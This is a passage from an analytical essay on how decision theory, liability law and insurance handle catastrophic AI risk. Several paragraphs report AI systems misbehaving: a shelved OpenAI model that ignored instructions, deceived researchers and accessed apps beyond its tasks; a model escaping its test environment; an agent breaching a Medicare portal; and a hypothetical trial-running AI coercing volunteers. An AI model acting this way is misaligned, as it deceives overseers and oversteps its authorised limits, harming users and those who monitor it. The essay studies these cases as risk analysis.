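| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million | 0.00001 |

In the thin-tailed case, the total settles at about 0.01. In the heavy-tailed case, every further row adds another 0.01, so the sum grows without limit and the expected loss is infinite, even though every catastrophe in the table is unlikely.

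Weitzman also showed that people can arrive at a heavy tail without assuming one. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from a limited record. Because the true width might be larger than their estimate, their forecast has to put more weight on extreme outcomes than a bell curve would. More data shrinks this extra weight but never removes it. This is a serious problem for AI, where the record is short and models keep changing. Weitzman concluded that cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about outcomes nobody has observed, not that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

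William Nordhaus objected in *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires welfare losses to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero, which implies that people would give up nearly everything to remove the tiniest chance of extinction, and nobody behaves like this. Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in a climate model and found that catastrophe required a combination of very strong warming, very severe damage from it, and governments that failed to change course. The last condition also applies to AI, because people can withdraw systems and rebuild fallbacks if they notice the trouble early enough.

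In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck argued that the harm from losing one more unit of consumption must have some upper limit. With a limit, the expected loss is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. The expected loss can still depend heavily on where the limit is, especially if probability falls slowly as losses grow. In the heavy-tailed column above, raising the largest possible loss from about 1,000 to about a billion triples the total, from 0.03 to 0.09. If each row were a fifth as likely as the row above instead of a tenth, the same change would raise the total more than seventyfold, from 0.07 to 5.1.

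So Nordhaus and Pindyck respond well to the problem of infinite expected loss, but not to Weitzman's broader point that assumptions about the extremes can dominate the result. The theorem also doesn't help us choose between two options that both have heavy tails. If refusing AI leaves the world slightly more exposed to a permanent loss, such as a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, then both expected losses are infinite and nobody can say which is larger.

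### Ruling out ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that decisions should not rest on average outcomes when ruin is possible. They define ruin as harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system, such as an ecosystem or the human population. In those cases, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. For harms that stay local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

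Their main argument is that a small risk of ruin accumulates when a bet is repeated. For example, a bet might double a gambler's money 99% of the time and take all of it the other 1%. The average holding nearly doubles every round, so a gambler who goes by the average should never stop. But after 300 rounds, only about 5% of gamblers (0.99^300) still have any money, and their enormous sums keep the average high. A civilization gets only one run of such bets, and no later gain can make up for ruin.

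If society accepted the 10% risk from the deployment example for 20 separate technologies, and each loss were ruinous, it would have a 12% chance of avoiding ruin (0.9^20). But if people learned enough from each deployment to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about 19%, however many technologies followed. The argument against accepting such a risk is therefore very strong if the risk stays the same each time, and weaker if people quickly learn to reduce it.

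Someone also has to decide which risks count as ruinous. Taleb and colleagues exclude nuclear power, at least on a limited scale, but include genetically modified crops. Farmers have grown these crops widely since the 1990s without any sign of ecological ruin. By the paper's logic, this doesn't prove the crops safe and no amount of ordinary experience could, which is an uncomfortable feature of a decision rule.

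Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precaution has risks of its own. A strict rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid every option, since refusing a technology can also cause serious harm. The rule seems to give clear advice only because people look at some dangers and ignore others. Suppose that instead of earning the company 10 in each period, the system saves 10 lives by spotting cancers early, and that the flaw would kill 150 people. Waiting still saves more lives on average. But nine times out of ten the system was safe all along, and 10 people it would have saved have died because of the delay, which is also an irreversible loss.

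Sunstein still accepts some precaution. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he supports paying extra to keep options open when a harm may be permanent, which is close to Arrow and Fisher's position. Taleb and colleagues could answer that deaths from delay, however tragic, are local harms from which society recovers. That answer seems right where ruin is a real possibility. Whether unreliable AI could cause ruin is disputed, because the case for permanent loss through accidents alone rests on argument and not on any observed event.

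People who fear more than accidents find it easier to decide whether to deploy. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to build self-improving AI to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, not merely slow down. The comparison is apt if there is a point past which the harm can't be undone. But a hospital trying out an AI pharmacist while it still employs human pharmacists can usually go back to relying on them.

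### Whether anyone can supply the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think the real problem with examples like these is the 10% figure. They recognise two sound ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers count similar past events, such as car accidents, and poker players calculate from a precise model of the game. Catastrophic AI risk has neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs and benefits of each policy are just as uncertain, and analysts may not know whether a policy would reduce or increase the risk.

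They also object on political grounds. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and reasonable people can reject a made-up number.

Decision theorists would reply that a company can't avoid relying on a probability by refusing to estimate it. In the example, deploying now is better than waiting only if the chance of a flaw is below about 7%. A company that deploys at once is acting as though the chance is below 7%, even if no one there has written down a figure. Writing down an estimate at least lets other people challenge it.

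This reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. It shows that every decision implies a range, not that anyone knows where in the range the truth lies. Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to look for policies that help across the whole range. Suppose the company could pay 1 to keep a manual fallback that reduces the loss from 150 to 50. If p is the chance of a flaw, deploying now with the fallback is worth:

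20 − 1 − 50p

| Chance of a flaw | Deploy now, no fallback | Deploy now with fallback | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 18 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| 20% | −10 | 9 | 8 |

Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 20% would both choose the fallback, so they don't need to agree on the probability first. This is the best argument for resilience over prediction. But at 40%, waiting is better again (6 against −1), and if the fallback didn't reduce a permanent loss, their disagreement would matter as much as before.

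### Releases that developers held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

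This failure is close to the kind that matters here, since an agent that exceeds its instructions while trying to finish a job can delete a database without any hostile aim. The benefit of waiting was also unusually clear, because the tests had already found the fault. OpenAI gave up some months of sales but avoided putting a known problem into its customers' systems.

Anthropic disclosed a broader pause on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that the company had held back one model from full internal use while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for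 AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic separately delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted this delay. The release pause concerned deliberate misuse, so it is evidence of how a developer weighs waiting but not of how it weighs accidents.

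Both companies described their decisions as comparisons with a standard, not as expected values. Jain spoke of a bar, and Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" for more capable models. A fixed standard lets a company act without agreeing on a probability, and employees can check whether the company has met it. But the company chooses the standard and can change it. Anthropic once had a rule that it would stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company later replaced this rule with more flexible responses.

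Developers also use stages much like the small trials above. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in isolated test environments during research, then monitoring them closely during internal use, and only then releasing them publicly with further safeguards. But even the first stage can fail. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment.

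Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because the company's research continues during the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that improves later models. Lifland expects that this rule, if kept up for the whole period of rapid progress, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate a 37-day delay for superintelligence, but they use a model from the same group, so the rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

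These figures measure how long a capability is delayed, but the value of waiting depends on what people learn or fix in the meantime. Six weeks may be enough to repair a filter, but it is far too short for a thousand hospitals to retrain staff to take over from an AI system.

### Why it is costly to wait alone

The worked example had one company in it. Add a rival with a similar system and separate flaws, and suppose that a company that waits while its rival deploys loses six tenths of its second-period earnings to that rival. If its system turns out to be safe, it earns 4 instead of 10, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The rival gains the other 5.4. The table gives the company's own payoff:

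| | Rival waits | Rival deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 9 | 3.6 |
| Company deploys now | 10.4 | 5 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 1.4 more by deploying now. The rival faces the same choice, so both deploy and get 5 each, though both would have got 9 by waiting. The incentive to deploy is stronger if outsiders bear part of the loss. A company that expected to bear only 50 of the 150 would value immediate deployment at 15 and would deploy even without a rival.

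In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, went further and argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

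That argument deserves some suspicion, because its conclusion is one the company would find profitable anyway. It also assumes that competitors' behaviour is fixed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes this and describes a "race to the top" in which careful practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy them. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and Amodei reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. In the table, a reputation for caution worth more than 1.4 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. It is unknown whether the real benefit is large enough, and the supporting evidence comes from a company with an interest in making that claim.

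Companies could reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting by agreeing to wait together, but American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on limiting what they sell. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. There are also reasons to distrust joint delay. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled the case. An AI company that decides on its own to wait doesn't break this rule, but it bears the whole competitive disadvantage. If it first seeks a promise from its rivals to wait as well, it takes on legal risk.

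OpenAI has called for common capability limits, with developers required to show adequate safeguards before building systems beyond each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. If companies settled these details among themselves, they could run into the antitrust problem. A law binding all of them would largely avoid that problem and, at least within one country, remove the advantage of deploying first. Amodei favours legislation letting a federal body decide when a training pause is warranted.

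Rules of this kind would apply to developers, but the companies that use AI face the same pressure. Suppose two payment firms adopt the same system, and only one keeps a trained manual team, which it almost never needs. That firm has higher costs every year and charges more, but its customers see no benefit until the system fails. They may move to the cheaper firm long before then.

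## Why liability and insurance do not put a price on the worst losses

Liability law could remove the cheaper firm's advantage by making it pay for the harm its failures cause. Suppose a payment firm with no manual team has a 1% chance each year of an outage that costs merchants $300 million, and a team costing $1 million a year would prevent almost all of that damage. The firm saves $1 million a year by dismissing the team if merchants bear the loss, but if the firm has to cover the loss itself, going without the team costs it about $3 million a year on average. Even a firm that cares only about profit would then keep the team.

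Insurance can turn that average into a yearly premium. An insurer that expects to pay out $3 million less to a firm with a manual team can charge it less, so the careful firm has lower costs. Insurers have done this before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company opened in 1866, when boiler explosions were common, and inspected the boilers it insured. But liability and insurance both depend on someone being able to pay for the loss.

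### A firm can lose only what it has

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested, but the people it harms can't claim the shareholders' other property. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs AI systems with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm to other people:

Expected harm = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

Expected payment = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

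The firm expects to pay for 0.5% of the harm. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, fifty times its cost. But it would reduce the firm's expected payments by only $25 million, so liability alone gives the firm too little reason to buy it.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Larger awards don't solve it, because a firm that owes $20 trillion still loses only $50 billion. Liability can even favour the more dangerous of two designs:

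| Design | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 500 | $40 billion | $80 million | $80 million |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million |

Judged by legal costs alone, B is the better choice, although its expected harm is 125 times as large.

A firm worth $1 trillion would expect to pay for a tenth of the harm, which is an improvement. But much of an AI company's market value reflects expected future profits, and a catastrophe could wipe out that value long before victims collected any damages.

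Japanese law gave TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, unlimited liability, but required it to arrange cover of only 120 billion yen for the site. Compensation for the 2011 disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times as much. TEPCO couldn't pay, so the government set up a fund to finance the payments and took control of the company. Most victims received money because the Japanese state was intact and could borrow.

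### Proving who caused the harm

Someone who sues usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a patient gets a wrong dose after a request passes through a drug database, a language model, a hospital's software and a dispensing agent, each from a different company. If the evidence points equally to all four, each has a 25% chance of being responsible. None reaches 50%, so all four might escape liability even though at least one was at fault.

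Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule that plaintiffs must identify who harmed them. Women injured by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken in pregnancy, couldn't tell which manufacturer's pills were responsible. In 1980 California's supreme court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. That worked because the pills were interchangeable, unlike a database and a dispensing agent.

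AI-related insurance claims already run into the millions, according to an Allianz Commercial analysis reported in Netzwoche's *KI beschäftigt Versicherer mit Forderungen in Millionenhöhe* (2026). It is often hard to prove whether AI caused a loss, or how much worse AI made it. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, the insurer Chubb also warns of greater uncertainty about evidence and higher legal costs, especially when a claim depends on showing a defect or negligence.

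Other rules leave losses with the people who suffer them. American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses to anyone who had no contract with the careless firm, so a shop that lost a week's sales in a payments outage might get nothing. Customers who do have a contract may have accepted a cap. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, Delta put its losses at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to single-digit millions. (Delta sued, and in 2025 a Georgia judge let most of its claims go ahead.)

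A lawsuit also needs working courts, surviving records and a defendant with money. A failure bad enough to threaten civilization could destroy all of these, so even a firm with unlimited wealth would have little reason to fear being sued over one.

### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil tries to address this problem by making firms pay before a catastrophe. Weil proposes strict liability for advanced AI, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. When a system causes a small harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Weil also wants developers to carry liability insurance.

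In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining, and some of them fall ill. The developer can easily compensate those patients, but the same tendency in a more capable system might have done far more damage.

To make the firm's expected payments match the expected harm, a court would divide the harm that ordinary liability misses by the number of near misses:

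punitive award = uncovered expected harm per year / near misses per year

In the example, ordinary liability leaves out about $9.95 billion a year. If near misses happen twice a year, each should cost the firm about $5 billion. A safeguard that halves both the near misses and the catastrophic risk would then save the firm about $5 billion a year, so the firm would be willing to pay $100 million for it.

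This is the most promising way to use liability against a catastrophe that nobody could pay for, but it works only if near misses are fairly common. If the firm had one every twenty years, the right award would be about $200 billion, four times what the firm owns. On these numbers, the firm could pay in full only if near misses happened at least once every five years. Ordinary AI mistakes are frequent enough, but a failure that can happen only when a thousand hospitals depend on one system may never occur on a smaller scale.

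The safeguard also has to reduce the catastrophic risk, because a firm could respond to large awards by suppressing only the small failures that lead to lawsuits. Large awards would also give the firm a reason not to look for those failures. OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by reviewing billions of past runs, and a company that expected to pay $5 billion for each discovery might never start such a review.

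American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. If a near miss did $5 million of harm, a ratio of nine would allow about $45 million, less than 1% of the $5 billion needed. In 2007 the court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and most victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. Courts are also slow to finalize large awards. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages for the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the Supreme Court limited the award to about $500 million in 2008, 19 years after the spill.

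Finally, the court would have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would make the award a tenth as large, and no one could determine from test records which estimate is right. A legislature could avoid the constitutional limits by charging developers a fee, but it would need the same estimate.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance works best when many customers face similar risks, their losses are independent, and each loss has a clear cause and amount. The insurer also needs enough data on past losses to estimate the average, and it must be able to survive the worst case. House fires in different towns meet these conditions fairly well.

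Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is only about $10 million, so $130 million is enough to cover the claims in almost every year. Now suppose that all the customers use one AI system, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for everyone at once. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

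That difference is expensive even in years without a claim, because the insurer has to raise the money beforehand. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the premiums are roughly:

| | Money needed beyond expected claims | Yearly cost per customer | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $30 million | $240 | $10,240 |
| All fail together | $9.9 billion | $79,200 | $89,200 |

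Few companies would pay $89,200 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

A small correlation between claims is enough to undermine risk pooling. The table below gives the standard deviation of yearly claims as a share of their average, using the formula that reduced a million test runs to the equivalent of a thousand.

| Correlation between customers' losses | 10,000 customers | 1 million customers |
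|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 99% |

An insurer becomes safer as it grows when its customers' losses are independent, but with a correlation of just 0.01 between those losses, having a hundred times as many customers makes almost no difference to its safety.

Hurricanes cause correlated losses too, but a hurricane in Florida doesn't damage houses in Japan, so reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, can spread such risks around the world. Failures of a widely used AI model may lack these geographic limits, according to a white paper by the broker Gallagher Re, described in Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Asia Insurance Review quotes a similar warning from Lockton Re and Armilla about "inherent correlation across seemingly diverse portfolios". Companies that sell reinsurance have a commercial interest in such warnings,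 but spreading risk does protect insurers less when losses happen together.

Even if the risk were spread perfectly, insurance could not cover the largest losses. The world's reinsurers together hold somewhat more than $700 billion of capital, and the $10 trillion loss in the example is about fourteen times that amount.

### What insurers say about shared weaknesses

In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St.Gallen published a study of this problem, *The AI resilience challenge*. According to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026), the study distinguishes concentration, where many companies depend on one provider, from correlation, where systems from different providers fail in similar ways. An insurer can find concentration by asking customers which suppliers they use, but correlation may show up only later, as similar claims or complaints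 from companies with no supplier in common.

The study sorts AI risks into four zones:

- limited losses that people understand, which existing policies can in principle cover
- losses with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable
- systemic risks whose causes and scale can hardly be known in advance

A deleted company database would usually belong in the first zone, and a faulty update like CrowdStrike's in the second. Risks can move between zones as companies adopt more AI or get better at recovering, so a customer could become more insurable by keeping a working fallback. Zurich recommends testing whether critical work can continue during a disruption, and that test is probably the most useful thing an insurer could require.

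University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread through entire industries. This warning is expert judgement, based on interviews with 50 people between July and September 2026, 36 of them Zurich executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study doesn't measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. The measurements of different models making the same mistakes are better evidence that the models' failures are correlated, though they don't show how much correlated failures could cost.

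### The spread of AI exclusions

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary property policies might cover hacking. They responded by excluding cyber losses and selling separate cyber policies.

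In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three:

| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
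| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

The wording is broad. Lyons describes it as covering any learning system or model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. A chatbot clearly qualifies, and a fraud filter that returns a score might too, if a court decides that a score is a response. The phrase "arising out of" is vague. If an AI agent drafts a maintenance schedule, a manager approves it and a boiler explodes, the insurer and the customer could argue for years about whether the explosion arose out of AI.

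It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Phillips (2026), in an opinion article in *Viewpoint*, counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed to adopt AI exclusions, but not all have used them. A lawyer Jergler interviewed expected uptake to become clear only as customers renewed their policies. Other insurers have moved the opposite way. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

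Insurers adopted the exclusions without having faced a wave of large payouts. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that Marsh, the insurance broker, has seen very limited AI claims so far. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said the industry needs to understand better how these risks add up. Lyons argues that insurers have reason to act early because a single badly calibrated AI inspection system could pass an entire defective production run and turn one faulty product into thousands of identical claims. An executive at the broker Aon made much the same point in 2025, saying insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one mistake that caused ten thousand losses at once.

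An insurance exclusion has mixed effects on safety. It leaves the customer to bear the full loss, which might make a large company more careful. But a small company that could go bankrupt anyway gains little from extra care, and it loses an insurer that might have inspected its systems.

### Policies that do cover AI

Some insurers now sell cover specifically for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla's policy was designed for models whose performance declines. If a customer-service system was right 95% of the time when the insurer assessed it and later fell to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. A single serious error by a system still right 95% of the time would not necessarily qualify.

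That design makes sense for an insurer, which can test a model's average accuracy beforehand, but that average may not reveal rare, very costly errors.

Cyber insurance has a similar gap. Many policies exclude failures of power grids, telecommunications and other shared infrastructure, the failures most likely to hit all customers at once. After CrowdStrike's update, Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion that the largest American companies lost, partly because their policies had high deductibles and low limits.

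AI developers face the same limits on a larger scale. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. That amount might pay for a serious accident, but it is 0.003% of $10 trillion.

Anthropic acknowledged the gap in the prospectus it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) reports a further statement in the prospectus that the company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". These warnings show that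 Anthropic isn't relying on insurance to pay for a catastrophe. They don't show that it considers one likely, because lawyers write such sections to protect a company from lawsuits by its investors.

Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short on a loss smaller than the worst case. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given some indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses, with no upper limit. These unlimited promises are worth only what the company can pay, so they don't remove the judgment-proof problem.

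### Three ways to cover what insurers won't

Governments and investors already take on some risks that ordinary insurers refuse. Nuclear accidents, terrorism and natural disasters have three quite different arrangements.

| | US nuclear liability | US terrorism insurance | Catastrophe bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The plant's insurers, up to $500 million | The insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines | Investors in the bond |
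| Who pays next | All reactor operators, up to about $16 billion in total | The government, 80% of the rest | Nobody |
| Upper limit | About $16 billion, after which Congress decides | $100 billion a year | The amount investors put in |
| Payment in advance for the outer layer | None | None | Interest, which rises with the perceived risk |

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies wouldn't build reactors without a limit on their liability. If damage exceeds one plant's insurance, every American operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the operators created an institute that inspects and rates plants, partly because they knew that one accident could hurt them all. The Act also simplifies compensation by directing claims to the operator's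 coverage and, for the most serious accidents, removing the need to prove fault.

These features would suit AI well. Patients harmed by the four-layer dispensing system could claim from one fund, which would then recover the money from the companies. Developers who had to pay for one another's accidents would have a reason to share information about near misses. But there are roughly 95 American reactors and only a handful of leading AI developers, so an AI pool would be much less diversified. And $16 billion is well below the cost of compensation after Fukushima.

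The terrorism scheme began in 2002, after reinsurers withdrew following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers must offer terrorism cover, and the government shares large losses. Suppose an insurer collects $5 billion a year in premiums and faces $3 billion of claims. It pays the first $1 billion, which is a fifth of its premiums, and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion. Its share is $1.4 billion, and the government pays the other $1.6 billion. The government can later recover some of its costs through a surcharge on policies. The scheme has kept cover available, but it has never paid a claim, so nobody knows how well it would work.

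Investors in a catastrophe bond put money into a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Because the money is already in the trust, nobody has to sue for it or worry that the payer has gone bankrupt. The trigger can be something easy to verify, such as wind speed. For AI, it might be a payment network being down for more than three days.

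Investors like catastrophe bonds mainly because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market. An AI catastrophe might bring down stock prices at the same time, so investors would want a higher return or stay away. The catastrophe bond market is worth tens of billions of dollars, well under 1% of the $10 trillion loss. The bonds may be most useful for AI as a source of information, because their interest rates would reflect how risky investors think AI is. But those rates would cover only disasters after which investors still expect to collect their returns.

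### Extending these schemes to AI

The Zurich study suggests that especially large AI losses may need arrangements shared between governments and insurers, and Cueto reports that it cites natural disaster and terrorism schemes as general examples. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has a different worry, which he states in the title *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). He proposes four policy interventions to build a strong American market for AI insurance, which he sees as "an accelerator, not a brake" on adoption.

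Whether insurance cover would make a catastrophe less likely depends on its terms. It could make adoption both faster and safer if it required customers to keep a tested fallback, but without that condition it could lead more hospitals to depend on the same system sooner.

In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed a more radical scheme in which the government would insure developers against losses that private insurers can't cover. Developers would have to buy this insurance at a price that reflects the risk. To set the price, officials would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The fees would help pay for safety research. In the earlier example, the firm would owe about $10 billion a year and save $5 billion by halving the risk.

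The main objection to a public backstop is that it subsidises risk. If the government promises to pay for the largest losses and charges nothing, companies have less reason to prevent them. Published estimates of the Price-Anderson subsidy run from about $600,000 to more than $20 million per reactor per year, largely because they make different assumptions about the chance and cost of a very large accident. A subsidy to AI developers would be even harder to estimate.

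This objection is right about free cover, but it can leave out the subsidy that already exists. Even without a backstop, the firm in the example imposes almost $10 billion a year of expected harm on other people without paying for it. A free backstop would move that cost from victims to taxpayers. It would make the firm less careful only where it covered losses the firm would otherwise have paid, such as the first $50 billion. A good scheme would leave the firm to pay those losses and charge it for cover on the rest.

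Governments find it politically difficult to charge enough for the risks they insure. America's public flood insurance programme has for decades charged many homeowners less than their risk justified. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt, and it still owed the Treasury more than $20 billion. Floods are far easier to price than AI catastrophes, because they happen every year and engineers can map where the water goes. AI developers would also lobby for low fees, and could argue that high ones would help foreign competitors.

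### Why a permanent loss has to be priced beforehand

All of these schemes move money from people who have escaped a disaster to people who haven't. That can work even for an enormous loss, as long as it is recoverable. Spread over the world's population, $10 trillion is a little over $1,200 per person, and governments could borrow it and repay it over decades. The money is useful because there are still builders, farms and factories to spend it on.

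No payment can compensate for a permanent loss to civilization. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. After a collapse from which no viable civilization could return, money could not buy repairs because the industries needed to make them would be gone. A lasting loss of human influence might leave people with plenty of money but no way to buy that influence back. After a local permanent loss, such as a patient's death, a court can at least order the company to support the family.

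Private insurance would not price such a loss correctly even if an insurer agreed to cover it. An insurer could sell a policy against human extinction for $1 and never pay a claim. The insurer is judgment-proof too, so competition would push the price towards zero no matter how high the risk was.

A price on permanent loss can therefore only work by changing what companies do before the loss happens. It could be a fee based on how widely a system is used and how hard it would be to replace, or the cost of complying with a rule that requires a working fallback. Either could be set too high or too low, because nobody knows the probability of such a loss. But money collected beforehand, unlike money paid afterwards, can make a permanent loss less likely by paying for pharmacists who still dispense by hand and for payment systems that can restart without AI.
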